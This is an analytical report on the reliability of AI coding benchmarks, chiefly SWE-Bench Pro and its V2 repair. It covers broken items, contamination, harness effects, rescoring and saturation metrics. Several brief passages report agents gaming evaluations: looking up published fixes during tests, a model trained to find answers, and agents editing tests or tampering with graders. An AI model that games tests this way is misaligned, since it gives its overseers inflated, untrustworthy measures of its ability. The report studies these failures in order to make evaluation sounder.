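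A trend drawn from mixed sources can be misleading. For example, Scale's leaderboard gives GPT-5.2 a score of 29.9%, while Wizwand's *Software Engineering on SWE-Bench Pro (public)*, a collection of published scores, lists 56% from OpenAI and 59% from another harness, CCA. Scale's board combines runs under the old and new limits, which may explain much of the difference. Someone who started with Scale's figure and ended with OpenAI's would see a 26-point rise for the same model.

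Harness effects vary too much for a standard correction. On CORE-Bench, changing the harness has moved a score by 44 points. When Dan and colleagues ran three models in three harnesses on their repaired edition of SWE-Bench Pro, two models' scores moved by less than 2 points and the third's by 7.5. The first two models were passing at least 95% of the items, so their scores had little room to change. Without a run of Mythos 5 in the harness that produced the 23.3%, nobody can say how many of the remaining 38.5 points are due to the model.

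### Why can steady progress produce a steep climb?

How much a pass rate rises when a model improves depends on how many items were just beyond the model's ability. A slightly better model could go from passing almost no items to almost all of them if every item were equally hard, but it would gain only a few points if the items ranged from trivial to nearly impossible.

The effect is easy to calculate if difficulty follows a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. Let *μ* be the average difficulty, *σ* the standard deviation (a measure of how widely the items are spread) and *θ* the model's ability on the same scale. If the model passes every item easier than *θ*, its pass rate is

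*p* = Φ((*θ* − *μ*)/*σ*),

where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a point. A pass rate of 23.3% puts the model 0.73 standard deviations below the average item, and 80.3% puts it 0.85 above. The rise therefore equals a gain in ability of 1.58 standard deviations.

Comparing this gain with the general pace of progress requires a common unit. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measures the length of a task by how long it takes a human expert. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which METR's fitted curve predicts the model will succeed half the time. GPT-5's was about 2 hours and 17 minutes.

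In METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) estimate that the length of tasks models can complete doubles every 3.6 months, which gives 2.2 doublings in eight months. If item difficulty is normally distributed, a rise from 23% to 80% spans 1.58 standard deviations. Steady progress could therefore explain the whole rise if the standard deviation were about 1.4 doublings (2.2 / 1.58) or less. At 1.4 doublings, about two-thirds of the items would take between 1/2.6 and 2.6 times as long as the typical one. If the typical item took four hours, that range would be about 1.5 to 10.5 hours.

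The table below is an illustration, not a measurement of SWE-Bench Pro. The model improves at the same pace in every column, and only the spread of the items differs.

| Months elapsed | Spread of 0.7 doublings | Spread of 1.4 doublings | Spread of 3 doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 23% | 23% | 23% |
| 2 | 53% | 37% | 29% |
| 4 | 80% | 52% | 36% |
| 6 | 95% | 68% | 43% |
| 8 | 99% | 80% | 50% |

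We don't know how much the items vary in difficulty. Deng and colleagues excluded the smallest fixes, and they describe the items as work that may take a professional hours to days. Both suggest that difficulty varies fairly little, but pass rates differed greatly between repositories.

The time a task takes people is also only a rough guide to how hard it is for a model. On METR's tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. So even if every item in a benchmark took people the same time, the items would still vary somewhat in difficulty for a model, and that would slow the rise in pass rates.

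The calculation also depends on METR's estimate of the doubling time. In January, METR (2026) put the doubling time since 2023 at about 131 days, which would give 1.9 doublings in eight months and lower the permitted spread from 1.4 to 1.2.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The horizons shifted considerably, and counting failed human attempts raised them by 28% to 47%, but the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. ErnestScribbler couldn't test whether METR had given the harder tasks to more skilled people, which could have distorted the doubling time too.

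The capability explanation is more plausible if we start from GPT-5's 41.8% under the looser limits, which is a fairer baseline. The rise from there to 80.3% is only 1.06 standard deviations. Eight months of progress would account for that if the spread were at most 2.1 doublings. Over the ten months between the two models, the limit would be 2.6 doublings.

OpenAI's own scores fit the smooth curve badly. GPT-5.2 scored 56% in December 2025, GPT-5.4 scored 57.7%, and GPT-5.5, which was out by May 2026, scored 58.6%. Under the middle column of the table, scores would have risen from 56% to over 80% in four months. Broken items may have lowered these models' scores, or the models may have improved at other kinds of work. The record on SWE-Bench Pro rose so fast because of Anthropic's models.

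### Practice on similar tasks

Some of the improvement probably came from training on tasks similar to the benchmark's. The number of suitable fixes in real projects limits this training, but developers have started to create additional tasks. *SWE-at-Scale* (October 2026) uses past bug fixes to generate new tasks that a grader can run. It came too late to explain the rise to 80.3%, but it shows how a company can obtain far more training tasks than the public record offers.

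Practice of this kind can produce useful skills. A judge model sorted the failures in the launch runs by cause. Claude Sonnet 4 submitted no answer in 56% of its failed attempts. More than half of those attempts ended because it had filled its context window, and another third because it got stuck repeating itself.

GPT-5 had similar trouble finishing. It passed about 56% of the items it submitted an answer for, more than twice its overall score. The items it left unfinished were probably harder, since lifting the limits raised its score to only 41.8%. Still, a model would have gained many points just by learning to manage its time and tools, and a programmer using it would have noticed the difference.

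Training on thousands of tasks in SWE-Bench Pro's unusual format could also raise a model's score without improving its code. The model might learn which details the hidden tests usually check and focus less on the rest.

Training can also reward a model for finding the answers, as it did at Poolside. Poolside's model gained 20 points in a weekend, equal to more than a third of the rise from 23.3% to 80.3%. Adams and colleagues became suspicious because the gain didn't carry over to other benchmarks.

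Anthropic's models improved on private tasks as well as on SWE-Bench Pro. Between Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, the SWE-Bench Pro score rose by 10.8 points, from 69.2% to 80%. The pass rate on the main set of FrontierCode, whose tasks Cognition keeps private, rose by 11.5 points, from 37.3% to 48.8%. On FrontierCode's Diamond subset, it doubled from 14.5% to 30.2%. Some of the original changes behind FrontierCode's tasks are public, so the models may have seen them. But a model that had only become better at finding or remembering SWE-Bench Pro's answers wouldn't have improved this much on FrontierCode.

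### What could leaked answers and selective reporting add?

GPT-5 came out before SWE-Bench Pro, so it could have learned the fixes only from the original projects. Later models may also have been trained on the benchmark's own files. Anthropic says it collected almost all of Mythos 5's training data before late March 2026, by which time the public items had been online for six months. Mythos 5 therefore had more opportunity than GPT-5 to learn the answers, but this doesn't show that it did. OpenAI found only mild contamination on Pro in its February tests, which didn't include Mythos 5.

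Agents could also have looked up the answers during the test. In Cursor's experiment, Opus 4.8's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0% when it could no longer access the answers, so looking them up can raise scores substantially. But Anthropic had reported only 69.2% for the same model, which is lower than Cursor's score without access to the answers. Lookup therefore probably inflated Anthropic's figures much less than it inflated Cursor's 87.1%. This evidence is indirect because the harnesses differed, and it concerns Opus 4.8 rather than Mythos 5.

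Companies also choose which settings to publish. OpenAI's comparison starts with a medium reasoning setting and ends with a maximum one. Moving from medium to high raised GPT-5's score by only 2.6 points under the old limits, but a newer model with a larger budget may gain more from extra reasoning.

The record score can only go up, because a weaker result never replaces a stronger one. When Claude Opus 5 scored 79.2% in July 2026, the record stayed at 80.3%. With many companies submitting results, the top score is also more likely to be a lucky one. On 731 items, the standard error at 80% is about 1.5 points, so luck could have added only a few points to the 57-point rise.

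The record is also hard to follow because the score tracker LLM Reference combines results produced in different ways in a single SWE-bench Pro ranking. Its list of 66 models includes results from Alibaba's Qwen team, which corrected faulty items before testing its models, and one from the developer Ornith, which counted solutions obtained by cheating as failures.

### How can a model pass more items than are sound?

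Mythos 5's score of 80.3% on 731 items is about 587 passes. If 200 of the items are broken, as OpenAI's agent-assisted review found, 531 are sound. Even if Mythos 5 passed all of those, it must also have passed at least 56 broken items. With the engineers' count of 249 broken items, the minimum rises to 105.

The same arithmetic applies to SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI found 82 of its 500 items faulty, so at most 418 (83.6%) are sound. Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier Anthropic model, scored 93.9%.

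| Benchmark and model | Score | Average passes | Broken items | Minimum passes on broken items | As a share of broken items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pro, Mythos 5 (June 2026) | 80.3% | 587 | 200 | 56 | 28% |
| Pro, Mythos 5 (June 2026) | 80.3% | 587 | 249 | 105 | 42% |
| Pro, Fable 5.2 (November 2026) | 93.0% | 680 | 200 | 149 | 75% |
| Pro, Fable 5.2 (November 2026) | 93.0% | 680 | 249 | 198 | 80% |
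| Verified, Mythos Preview | 93.9% | 470 | 82 | 52 | 63% |

These are minimums, because the models probably failed some sound items too. For instance, if Mythos 5 passed 95% of the sound items on Pro, it passed between 83 and 129 of the broken ones. The figures for Pro assume that Anthropic used the original 731 public items.

Readers of OpenAI's February announcement noticed the contradiction. In an online discussion titled *SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*, one of them concluded from Anthropic's scores that a model could evidently solve the problems OpenAI had called incorrect. SWE-bench's co-creator Ofir Press congratulated Anthropic and took the 93.9% score as a sign that Verified was saturated, as eventually happens to every benchmark.

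A model can pass a broken item for several innocent reasons, one being that some faults make items easier. Excluding the 30 to 69 Pro items whose main fault was lax tests leaves 170 to 180 broken items, whose faults would mostly make a correct answer fail. Mythos 5 must have passed at least 26 to 36 of these.

A strong model may also pass some of the broken items legitimately, by inferring an unstated name from the project's conventions or happening to choose the interpretation the tests require. Dan and colleagues compared results before and after repairing the instructions of 27 items. For nine of these items, at least one system had passed even with the faulty instructions. The auditors may also have been too strict, calling an item broken when a good programmer could have worked out what it required.

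The model may have known the missing detail because it had seen the fix, in training or during the test, which would make its score suspect. OpenAI favoured this explanation for SWE-Bench Verified, where it found that models that had seen a problem were more likely to pass its underspecified tests.

Repeated runs would help distinguish the two readings. A model that guesses between plausible names should pass in some runs and fail in others, while one that has memorized the right name should pass nearly every time. An auditor could also check whether the passing code contains details that appear in neither the instruction nor the repository.

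The later scores are harder to explain without leaked answers. Opus 5.5 reached 89.9% in October 2026 and Fable 5.2 reached 93.0% in November. If these runs used the original items, Fable 5.2 passed at least three-quarters of those that OpenAI had judged broken. Either it guessed right remarkably often, OpenAI's audits were far too strict, or the model had seen the answers. But Anthropic may have used a corrected set of items. LLM Reference notes that Anthropic doesn't state the harness for either score, or say which part of the benchmark it used for Opus 5.5.

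### Evidence that the models really improved

Leaked answers probably didn't drive most of the rise on the public items. The best evidence is that scores rose almost as much on code that the models couldn't have found online. In 2025, the highest score on SWE-Bench Pro's 276 commercial items was Claude Opus 4.1's 17.8%. By September 2026, according to Morph, Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 had reached 51.5%, a rise of 33.7 points. Between the same two sets of runs, the best score in Scale's tests of the public items rose by 35.6 points, from 25.9% to 61.5%.

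Both comparisons start from runs under the old turn and spending limits, so part of each rise comes from the larger budget. The similarity is also stronger evidence about Scale's tests than about Anthropic's, because Scale's leaderboards had no entry for Mythos 5 or Fable 5. Still, a model is unlikely to have gone from 18% to over 50% on private startup code without becoming a better programmer, even with some help from its harness.

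Later models also did better when Dan and colleagues repaired the items and blocked network access. Claude Opus 5, which had scored 79.2% in Anthropic's test, passed 99.4% of the repaired set. Part of the increase comes from discarding 89 items and clarifying others. But if Opus 5 had originally passed most items by looking up answers, its score should have fallen sharply.

A model can reproduce a fix from its training data even without network access. Dan and colleagues acknowledge that the fixes were public before the models they tested were released. They also left every reference solution unchanged, so a memorised copy of the original fix would still pass.

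Muse Spark 1.1 scored 10 points higher on the public items than on the commercial ones. Memorised fixes could explain that gap, but so could harder code in the commercial set. The gap could also be due to chance if the model tends to pass or fail items from the same repository together.

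## How is a flawed benchmark repaired?

When an audit finds a faulty item, the benchmark's makers can rewrite the instruction, change the tests or the grader, or drop the item. The AI companies Scale AI and Reflection AI published a well-documented example, SWE-Bench Pro V2, in October 2026. It repairs only the 731 public items.

### From 731 items to 642

Dan and colleagues began with 40 items whose reference solutions contained test files or whose instructions didn't follow the standard template. In a second round, an automated audit flagged 387 items, cleared 326 and crashed on 18. Engineers revised the flagged items and repeated the audit until about 700 of the 731 passed. The other 30 or so never passed because fixing them took more than editing the item, but the team kept them for the time being. The team also blocked agents' access to the network and the later project history. Instead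 of only instructing agents not to edit the tests, as before, it changed the grader to undo any edits they make.

The third round used the two audits that compared instructions with tests and examined failed runs, which flagged 200 items. Twenty-three contracted engineers, each working in a programming language they use professionally, checked every flag in a total of 404 hours, or about two hours per item. They had to cite the line that supported or refuted each claim, and a second engineer independently reviewed the high-priority ones. The team discarded 89 of the 200 items, edited 68 and left 43 as they were.

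A final review of the whole set then led to 340 of the 391 repaired items in the release. The other 51 came from confirmed flags.

| Fault | Repaired | Discarded |
|---|---|---|
| Tests require something the instruction doesn't state | 119 | 22 |
| Instruction contradicts the tests | 10 | 5 |
| Instruction gives away the solution or the tests | 18 | 4 |
| Tests miss part of the change | 1 | 33 |
| Faulty grader or environment | 228 | 19 |
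| Other | 15 | 6 |
| Total | 391 | 89 |

Of the 119 instructions that gained a missing requirement, 94 gained it in the final review. Either the earlier audits had missed most of these gaps, or the final reviewers were more willing to add helpful details.

Of the released items, 167 have a new instruction, 223 have changes only to their own grading files, and one has an extra check in its tests. The other 251 differ from the originals only in the grader improvements that the team made for every item.

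Many of the grader's faults were unrelated to programming skill. For Go items, it ran the entire project's tests, which could exhaust the memory or the time limit. For some Python items, it started up to 128 test processes at once and crashed without running a test. The team limited the Go tests to the relevant parts of the project and capped the Python processes at four.

### Why leave the tests alone?

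The engineers' rule was that if a hidden test checks something the reference solution adds, the instruction must state the required behaviour without explaining how the reference solution achieves it. They could not change a test to suit an instruction, or rewrite an instruction to match a wrong test. If the tests were at fault, they discarded the item.

Dan and colleagues argue that weakening a test to fit an instruction changes what the benchmark measures. Another good reason for the rule against weakening tests is that one of their audits started from answers that strong models had written and the tests had rejected. If engineers had loosened the tests until those answers passed, the models' habits would have helped define a correct answer.

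One discarded item comes from the email company Proton's web apps. According to its instruction, a function receives an `Element` (one part of a web page), but the test gives it a `Document` (the whole page). Changing the instruction to say `Document` would have made the item possible to pass, but it would also have copied the test's mistake into the task.

Another discarded item asks for a cache in Flipt to store recent results. The tests check only error cases, so an answer would pass even if its function for saving a result did nothing and its function for reading one always reported failure. Repairing this item would have required new tests, which the engineers did not write.

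Instructions that leaked the solution were easier to repair. The Tutanota instruction had named the function and the block of code to change. It now requires only that the program turn an error from the encryption library into one of its own errors.

Other maintainers do change tests. In its notes on version 2.1, Terminal-Bench (2026) describes an item that asked for a PostgreSQL query but had tests written for the output of a different system, Spark SQL. The team rewrote the item to use PostgreSQL throughout. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* found a similar conflict in ScienceAgentBench, where an instruction asked for molecules in a chemical notation but the grader expected drug names. It suggests changing either the instruction or the grader, but recommends that a person approve the choice because it affects what the item tests. Keeping such items matters more for a small benchmark like Terminal-Bench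 2.0, which had only 89 items, as many as Dan and colleagues threw away.

Someone who knows the answer can easily overlook a gap in an instruction, so each rewritten instruction went to a second engineer who had seen neither the original item nor the reference solution. That engineer wrote a solution from the new text, and the team accepted the rewrite only if the solution passed the hidden tests.

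SWE-Bench Pro Verified, a separate repair of SWE-Bench Pro, refined 102 items and checked the changes by having models attempt the refined items. An engineer who hasn't seen the fix can better judge whether a task description is complete, because a model may remember a detail that the description omits. But one engineer's success doesn't show that the tests accept every other correct solution.

The repair probably did less about tests that accept wrong answers. Dan and colleagues classified 34 items as having tests that missed part of the change. OpenAI's engineers had found about twice as many, and the *TESTJACK* audit had found even more. Unless those audits were much too strict, dozens of such items remain in V2. A blind solution can't expose them, because a correct answer passes a lax test too. The team's last check can't expose them either, because it confirmed only that every reference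 solution passes and that an unchanged program always fails.

### Two repairs that changed the grade

One Flipt item requires a new way to configure tracing, which records how requests move through a program. A correct answer also updates `advanced.yml`, a sample configuration file that the tests read. The hidden tests include their own edits to the same file. The old grader left the agent's version in place, so the hidden edits could not be applied, and the answer failed before any test could run.

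The new grader first restores every file that the hidden tests edit. Claude Opus 5's answer, which had failed under the old grader, then passed unchanged. This fault had caused a total of 44 runs by Opus 5 and the open-weight model GLM-5.3 to fail on the original benchmark, but caused none to fail with the new grader.

The Vuls item in which systems reported `Sample.app` instead of `Sample` needed a new instruction. The hidden test uses an application whose name and other details can't be read. The original instruction was to keep names "exactly as returned", so systems reported either the folder's full name or the text of the error message. The new instruction is to use the folder's name "with its .app extension removed" and to leave unreadable fields empty.

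No system had solved this item with the old instruction, but all five that tried it with the new one did. The team made the same comparison for 27 rewritten instructions. With the old wording, there were 18 items that no system could solve. All the frontier systems now solve 15.

### Scores on the repaired set

Dan and colleagues ran 11 systems with a 50-minute limit per item. The table gives each system's pass rate on all 642 items and on a Hard split of 51.

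| Model | Harness | All items | Hard split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Claude Code | 99.4% | 98.0% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Claude Code | 99.1% | 92.2% |
| Kimi K3 | mini-swe-agent | 97.5% | 88.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Codex | 96.9% | 90.2% |
| GLM-5.3 | mini-swe-agent | 95.6% | 84.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Codex | 95.5% | 82.4% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | mini-swe-agent | 94.9% | 58.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Claude Code | 93.2% | 88.2% |
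| GPT-5.6 Terra | Codex | 92.4% | 86.3% |
| Inkling | mini-swe-agent | 89.9% | 56.9% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | mini-swe-agent | 87.2% | 52.9% |

At least one system solved each item, so none is impossible. Opus 5 failed only four. Some of the other failures reflect speed as well as skill. Gemini reached the time limit on 78 items. Its unfinished answers still passed on 65 of them, but the other 13 make up more than a third of its failures.

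The team built the Hard split from items that at least two of five model families had failed. Experts removed three of the 54 candidates, leaving 51. Differences between models are easier to see on this split than on the full set. GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3.8 Flash do about equally well on the other 591 items, but Astra solves 46 of the Hard items and Gemini solves 30.

The split has only 51 items, so smaller differences in score are weak evidence that one system is better than another. Opus 5 leads Fable 5.1 by three items, and Dan and colleagues say the split can't separate the top four systems. Choosing items by past failures also selects some that systems failed by chance. In a related experiment with three models and three harnesses, the item, model and harness did not explain about 65% of the variation in whether an attempt passed. The engineers also rewrote 39 of the 51 instructions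 after choosing the split, so some of the failures that made an item look hard may have been caused by its old wording.

### Is it useful if the best models have almost solved it?

A benchmark on which the leading system scores 99.4% on the day of release can't measure that system's next improvement. Dan and colleagues accept this, and say that ranking the top systems would require harder items than those in the public set. They still see several uses for V2. The near-perfect scores show that small differences among the leaders are not differences in ability. Most systems in use are not the strongest available, and their scores on V2 still vary. Haiku 5.5 failed about 20 times as many items as Opus 5.

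They also propose using the set to compare costs, since every system can attempt the same solvable items. Kimi K3, for instance, used 1.3 million tokens per solved item in one harness and 2.6 million in another, with similar pass rates. A company that changes its coding agent can also run V2 to check whether the change broke anything. If the agent fails an item that all recent systems solve, the company has a good reason to investigate.

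These uses are reasonable, but SWE-Bench Pro became popular for a different one, showing how quickly the best models were improving. V2 also can't extend that record backwards until someone runs older models on it. GPT-5, whose 23.3% began the rise to 80.3%, is not among the 11 systems.

### Can the owner repair its own benchmark?

Scale AI had a stake in how many items were kept, and Jeff Da, who helped create the original benchmark, also co-led the repair while at Reflection AI. Outsiders had found many of the faults first. In the online discussion of *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, the programmer who judged 15% to 24% of the items unsolvable reported raising the problem with the maintainers and getting no reply.

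Dan and colleagues address the risk of error mainly by reviewing every item and using the blind solutions to check their rewrites. They are also releasing the repaired items, the scripts and the grade for every run, so anyone can compare the old and new instructions and rerun the graders. Their list of released material doesn't include the engineers' verdicts, which would show why they rejected the flags on 45 items. An outside audit of a random sample from V2 would test the repair better than the owner's account of it, and would take only two hours per item.

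Memorisation remains a problem, as Dan and colleagues acknowledge, because repairing an item can't make its answer secret again. This may not matter much to a company comparing two harnesses with the same model, because the model has memorised the same fixes in both cases. It matters more when V2 is used to compare different models.

The repair also makes it harder to check for contamination by comparing a model's scores on the public and commercial items. Models will now tend to score higher on V2 than on the commercial items partly because only the public items have been repaired. Anyone comparing the two sets will have to use the original public items, with their faults, or wait for Scale to repair the commercial set in the same way.

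### Terminal-Bench 4.1: new graders for old answers

Terminal-Bench's maintainers made a simpler repair in November 2026. Version 4.1 changes only the graders and keeps the 66 items, instructions and working environments of version 4.0. According to Artificial Analysis, the new graders no longer reject certain valid solutions, and they run an agent's code with restricted permissions so that it can't tamper with the grading.

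Artificial Analysis graded the saved output of each attempt with the new software, so it did not need to run the agents again. This is possible because Terminal-Bench has kept the agent and the grader in separate containers since version 3.0. According to Terminal-Bench, the files an agent produces, such as a program, a database or a mathematical proof, are saved at the end of the attempt and then copied to the grader.

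Without rescoring, a correction to the graders can look like progress in the models. Suppose an old model and a new one both solve 60% of the items, but the old graders reject one correct answer in ten. The old model's recorded score is 54%, while the new model, graded with the corrected software, scores 60% and appears to be 6 points better. Regrading the old model's saved answers removes the difference. It is also the only way to correct the score of a model that its developer has withdrawn and that can no longer be run.

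Artificial Analysis keeps an attempt's 4.0 score if the new grader can't process the saved output, or if the result changed only because the grader's verdicts on the same answer vary between runs. Both exceptions are sensible, since a zero for an unreadable file wouldn't measure the model's performance, and a random change isn't a correction. But a score labelled 4.1 may therefore include some 4.0 grades, and the methodology doesn't include a count of them.

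### When the agents have to start again

Rescoring works only if the agent would have produced the same answer under the new version. In V2, the Flipt repair left the task unchanged, so the new grade for Opus 5's answer is fair. Old answers to the Vuls item can't be rescored because the repair changed the task's text. The agent kept the name `Sample.app` because it was following the original instruction to keep names as they were. Grading that answer again would repeat the unfair failure and wouldn't show what the agent would have written with the new text.

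Changes to the working environment have the same effect. Terminal-Bench 4.0 gave every item an eight-hour time limit. An agent that ran out of time under a shorter limit might have finished under the new one, but no one can tell from its saved files.

Terminal-Bench has built these distinctions into its version numbers:

| What changed | Example of a new version | What to do with old results |
|---|---|---|
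| Instructions, environments, resources or the set of items | 4.0 to 5.0 | Run the agents again |
| Graders | 4.0 to 4.1 | Grade the saved answers again |
| Documentation and other details that don't affect results | 4.0.0 to 4.0.1 | Keep them |

Version 4.0 needed new runs. It fixed 19 of version 3.0's 74 items and dropped eight others. Reasons for dropping an item included that its solution had been published or that all the latest models always solved it. Dropping an item doesn't require a new run if the results for each item are public, because anyone can then recalculate an old score without it.

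Version 2.1 came out before this rule, but would have counted as a major release under it. It fixed 28 of the 89 items in 2.0. Nine had stopped working properly because software they downloaded had changed, and eight allowed too little time, memory or other resources for at least one valid approach. Claude Code with Opus 4.6 gained the most, at 12.1 points. The order of the systems hardly changed. *Benchmarks as Software* found a correlation of 0.958 between the rankings of 19 agents before and after the repair, where 1 would mean an identical order. Either version could therefore be used to find the best agent, but scores from one could not be compared with scores from the other.

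SWE-Bench Pro V2 clearly needs new runs because so many of its instructions changed. Regrading old answers is unreliable even for the other 475 released items, whose instructions stayed the same, because agents in the old environments could look up the fix, and a copied fix would also pass the new grader. A full run of V2 in Claude Code costs around $1,900, or about $2.90 per item, which is low enough that a new run is usually the better choice.

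V2 will also need further maintenance. Its grader still downloads software from the internet for 32 items, so those items could break the same way the nine in Terminal-Bench 2.0 did.

### How rescoring goes wrong

Regrading old answers with new software can produce wrong grades. *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (Liu, 2026) examined rescoring on τ²-bench, which tests agents on customer service. The benchmark saves a record of the agent's actions, and the software regrades them by rebuilding the environment and repeating them.

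For four files of telecom results, the software didn't detect the agent's mode and rebuilt the environment without some of the tools the agent had used, so the repeated actions had no effect. The software printed warnings but kept running, and the scores fell by 59 to 82 points. Terminal-Bench's method is less prone to this fault because it saves the finished files instead of repeating the steps that produced them.

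A correct rescoring can change a benchmark's rankings. After τ²-bench's maintainers fixed the grading of its banking tasks, Gemini 3 Flash moved from ninth place to a tie for fifth. The maintainers had warned users that the old and new scores weren't comparable, but they gave no such warning when they changed the grading criteria for 14 of the 50 airline tasks. Liu applied the new criteria to 800 saved attempts, and 77 verdicts changed, some from pass to fail and others from fail to pass.

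Liu recommends that every score be labeled with the version of the grader that produced it, and that maintainers publish a table of scores before and after each rescoring. The software should also stop when too many repeated actions give different results from the originals. When τ²-bench reached version 2.0, its maintainers put the new results on a separate page of the leaderboard.

When a repair is meant to stop cheating, rescoring can show that an old trick no longer works, but a new agent may find another. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) tried three such repairs on two benchmarks and concluded that maintainers have to follow the rescoring with new runs. Those runs should test whether agents can reach the hidden information by another route and whether an honest agent can still solve the item. An old attempt that cheated doesn't show whether the agent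 could have solved the item honestly.

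## When should a benchmark be withdrawn?

Repairing a benchmark takes skilled people and usually requires running the models again, so organisations often move to another benchmark instead. Withdrawing a benchmark can mean four things. A developer can stop reporting its models' scores. Someone who recommended the benchmark can retract the recommendation. An index, which combines several benchmarks into one score, can drop it. Or the maintainers can retire it by closing the leaderboard and telling people to stop using it.

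### Who has withdrawn what?

On 23 February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and asked other developers to do the same. OpenAI doesn't maintain the benchmark, though Latent Space's *The End of SWE-Bench Verified*, an interview with two members of the OpenAI team, treated this as the benchmark's end. On 19 February, the maintainers had finished testing the current generation of models for their own leaderboard (Willison 2026, *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update*). In mid-November, SWE-bench still listed Verified as a live leaderboard, and Anthropic had continued to report scores on it.

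On 8 July, OpenAI made a milder second decision, retracting its recommendation of SWE-Bench Pro and advising developers to "carefully examine results". The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests* described this as a call to ditch the benchmark, which goes further than OpenAI's wording. OpenAI named no replacement this time, but said it hoped experienced developers would write new benchmarks.

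Indexes change more often. Artificial Analysis launched its Coding Agent Index in May 2026 with three components and had revised it seven times by November:

| Version | Month in 2026 | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | May | Starts with a hard subset of SWE-Bench Pro, Terminal-Bench 2.0 and SWE-Atlas-QnA |
| 1.1 | June | Drops the SWE-Bench Pro subset and adds DeepSWE |
| 1.2, 1.3 | July | Requires answers on SWE-Atlas-QnA to meet every criterion |
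| 1.4 | August | Moves to Terminal-Bench 2.1 and gives cheating attempts a score of zero |
| 1.5 | September | Moves to Terminal-Bench 4.0 and DeepSWE 1.1 |
| 2.0 | October | Replaces DeepSWE with FrontierCode 1.1 and rewords some SWE-Atlas-QnA criteria |
| 2.1 | November | Moves to Terminal-Bench 4.1 and FrontierCode 2.0 |

The index dropped SWE-Bench Pro a month before OpenAI retracted its recommendation of the benchmark, and the version history doesn't include a reason. DeepSWE stayed in the index for about four months. Of the original three components, only SWE-Atlas-QnA still has the same tasks, and its grading has changed several times.

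People who run an index need less evidence to drop a benchmark than the benchmark's maintainers need to retire it, because anyone who still finds it useful can keep running it after the index drops it. The relevant evidence also depends on who is deciding. A developer announcing a new model needs a benchmark that can distinguish between the best systems, but a company choosing a cheap model may not.

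### Has the benchmark saturated?

The most common reason for moving on is saturation, meaning that the best systems are too close to the ceiling to tell apart. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, turn this into a number. They take the best score *s*₁ and the fifth-best *s*₅, and divide the gap by its standard error:

*R* = (*s*₁ − *s*₅)/SE, and *S* = exp(−*R*²).

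*S* is close to 1 when the top five scores are nearly equal. The researchers call a benchmark highly saturated if *S* is 0.7 or more, and 29 of the 60 language-model benchmarks they examined were.

The formula readily classifies benchmarks as saturated because it calculates the standard error as if a benchmark of *n* items had only √*n*. Akhtar and colleagues do this to keep a few enormous benchmarks from dominating the results, but it reduces Verified's 500 items to about 22. With a top score of 80.9%, Verified would reach 0.7 if the fifth-best system were within about 7.5 points of the best. If the calculation used all 500 items, chance would explain a gap of only about 5 points, or less when both systems attempt the same items. In February, most leading models were scoring around 80%, so Verified was probably saturated by either calculation.

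Scores can also cluster well below the ceiling. Akhtar and colleagues call this stagnation and warn that a new kind of model may later score higher. Their index doesn't separate stagnation from clustering near the ceiling, because it uses the best score so far as its estimate of the ceiling. LiveBench, a regularly updated benchmark, gets 0.99 on the index even though its top scores are only about 79%.

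Verified's scores had stagnated by February, but they had not reached their limit. The record had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, still below the 87% to 95% at which SWE-bench's creators expected saturation, according to Latent Space. By April, Claude Mythos Preview had scored 93.9%, although it must have passed many faulty items to do so.

Hiding test items doesn't seem to prevent saturation. Akhtar and colleagues found no meaningful difference in saturation between public and private benchmarks, though the evidence is weak because only four were private. The result makes sense, since secrecy can keep a model from memorising answers but not from getting better at the tasks. They also found less saturation on larger benchmarks, partly because the formula gives those benchmarks a smaller standard error.

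Saturation, when every system passes a benchmark, may show that the systems have mastered the task if the tests are sound. High scores on SWE-bench Verified don't support that conclusion, because METR's study, *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main*, found that maintainers would reject about half of the answers that passed the benchmark's tests.

### Can anyone put a limit on the contamination?

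Contamination does less harm if an evaluator can put an upper limit on how much it adds to a score. If memorised answers add at most one point, they can't account for a ten-point lead. OpenAI gave examples of recalled fixes for SWE-bench Verified, but no such limit.

OpenAI reported that GPT-5.2 had passed 31 items that the company considered almost impossible. These items make up 6.2% of the benchmark, slightly more than the 6.0-point rise in the record score over six months. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because GPT-5.2 may have guessed some of the answers and other models contributed to the record. Still, knowing later Django releases could plausibly affect a model's score as much as half a year of progress.

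Removing the contaminated items from Verified wouldn't work, because every fix in it comes from a popular public project. A developer would have to filter much of Django's history out of the training data to be confident that its model hadn't seen the answers.

### Do the faulty items use up the headroom?

Another test compares the number of faulty items with the number that the best system still fails. When the record score on Verified was 80.9%, about 95 of its 500 items were unsolved, and OpenAI had found 82 faulty items in the whole set. If all the faulty items were among the unsolved, a perfect system could improve on the record by only about 13 items, or 2.6 points.

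The items a system fails don't have to match the faulty items, since GPT-5.2 evidently passed some that should have been almost impossible. OpenAI's method of choosing items to audit gives a rough limit on how far the two groups can differ. It audited the 138 items that its older model o3 didn't solve consistently. A system that scores 80.9% should pass nearly everything that o3 solved every time, so nearly all of its 95 failures should be among those 138. The audit found no serious fault in 56 of the 138, so the other failures, at least 39, must be on faulty items.

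| Faulty items the best system passes | Faulty items it fails | Sound items it fails | Real room for improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 82 | 13 | 2.6 points |
| 31 (as many as GPT-5.2's surprising passes) | 51 | 44 | 8.8 points |
| 43 (the most possible) | 39 | 56 | 11.2 points |

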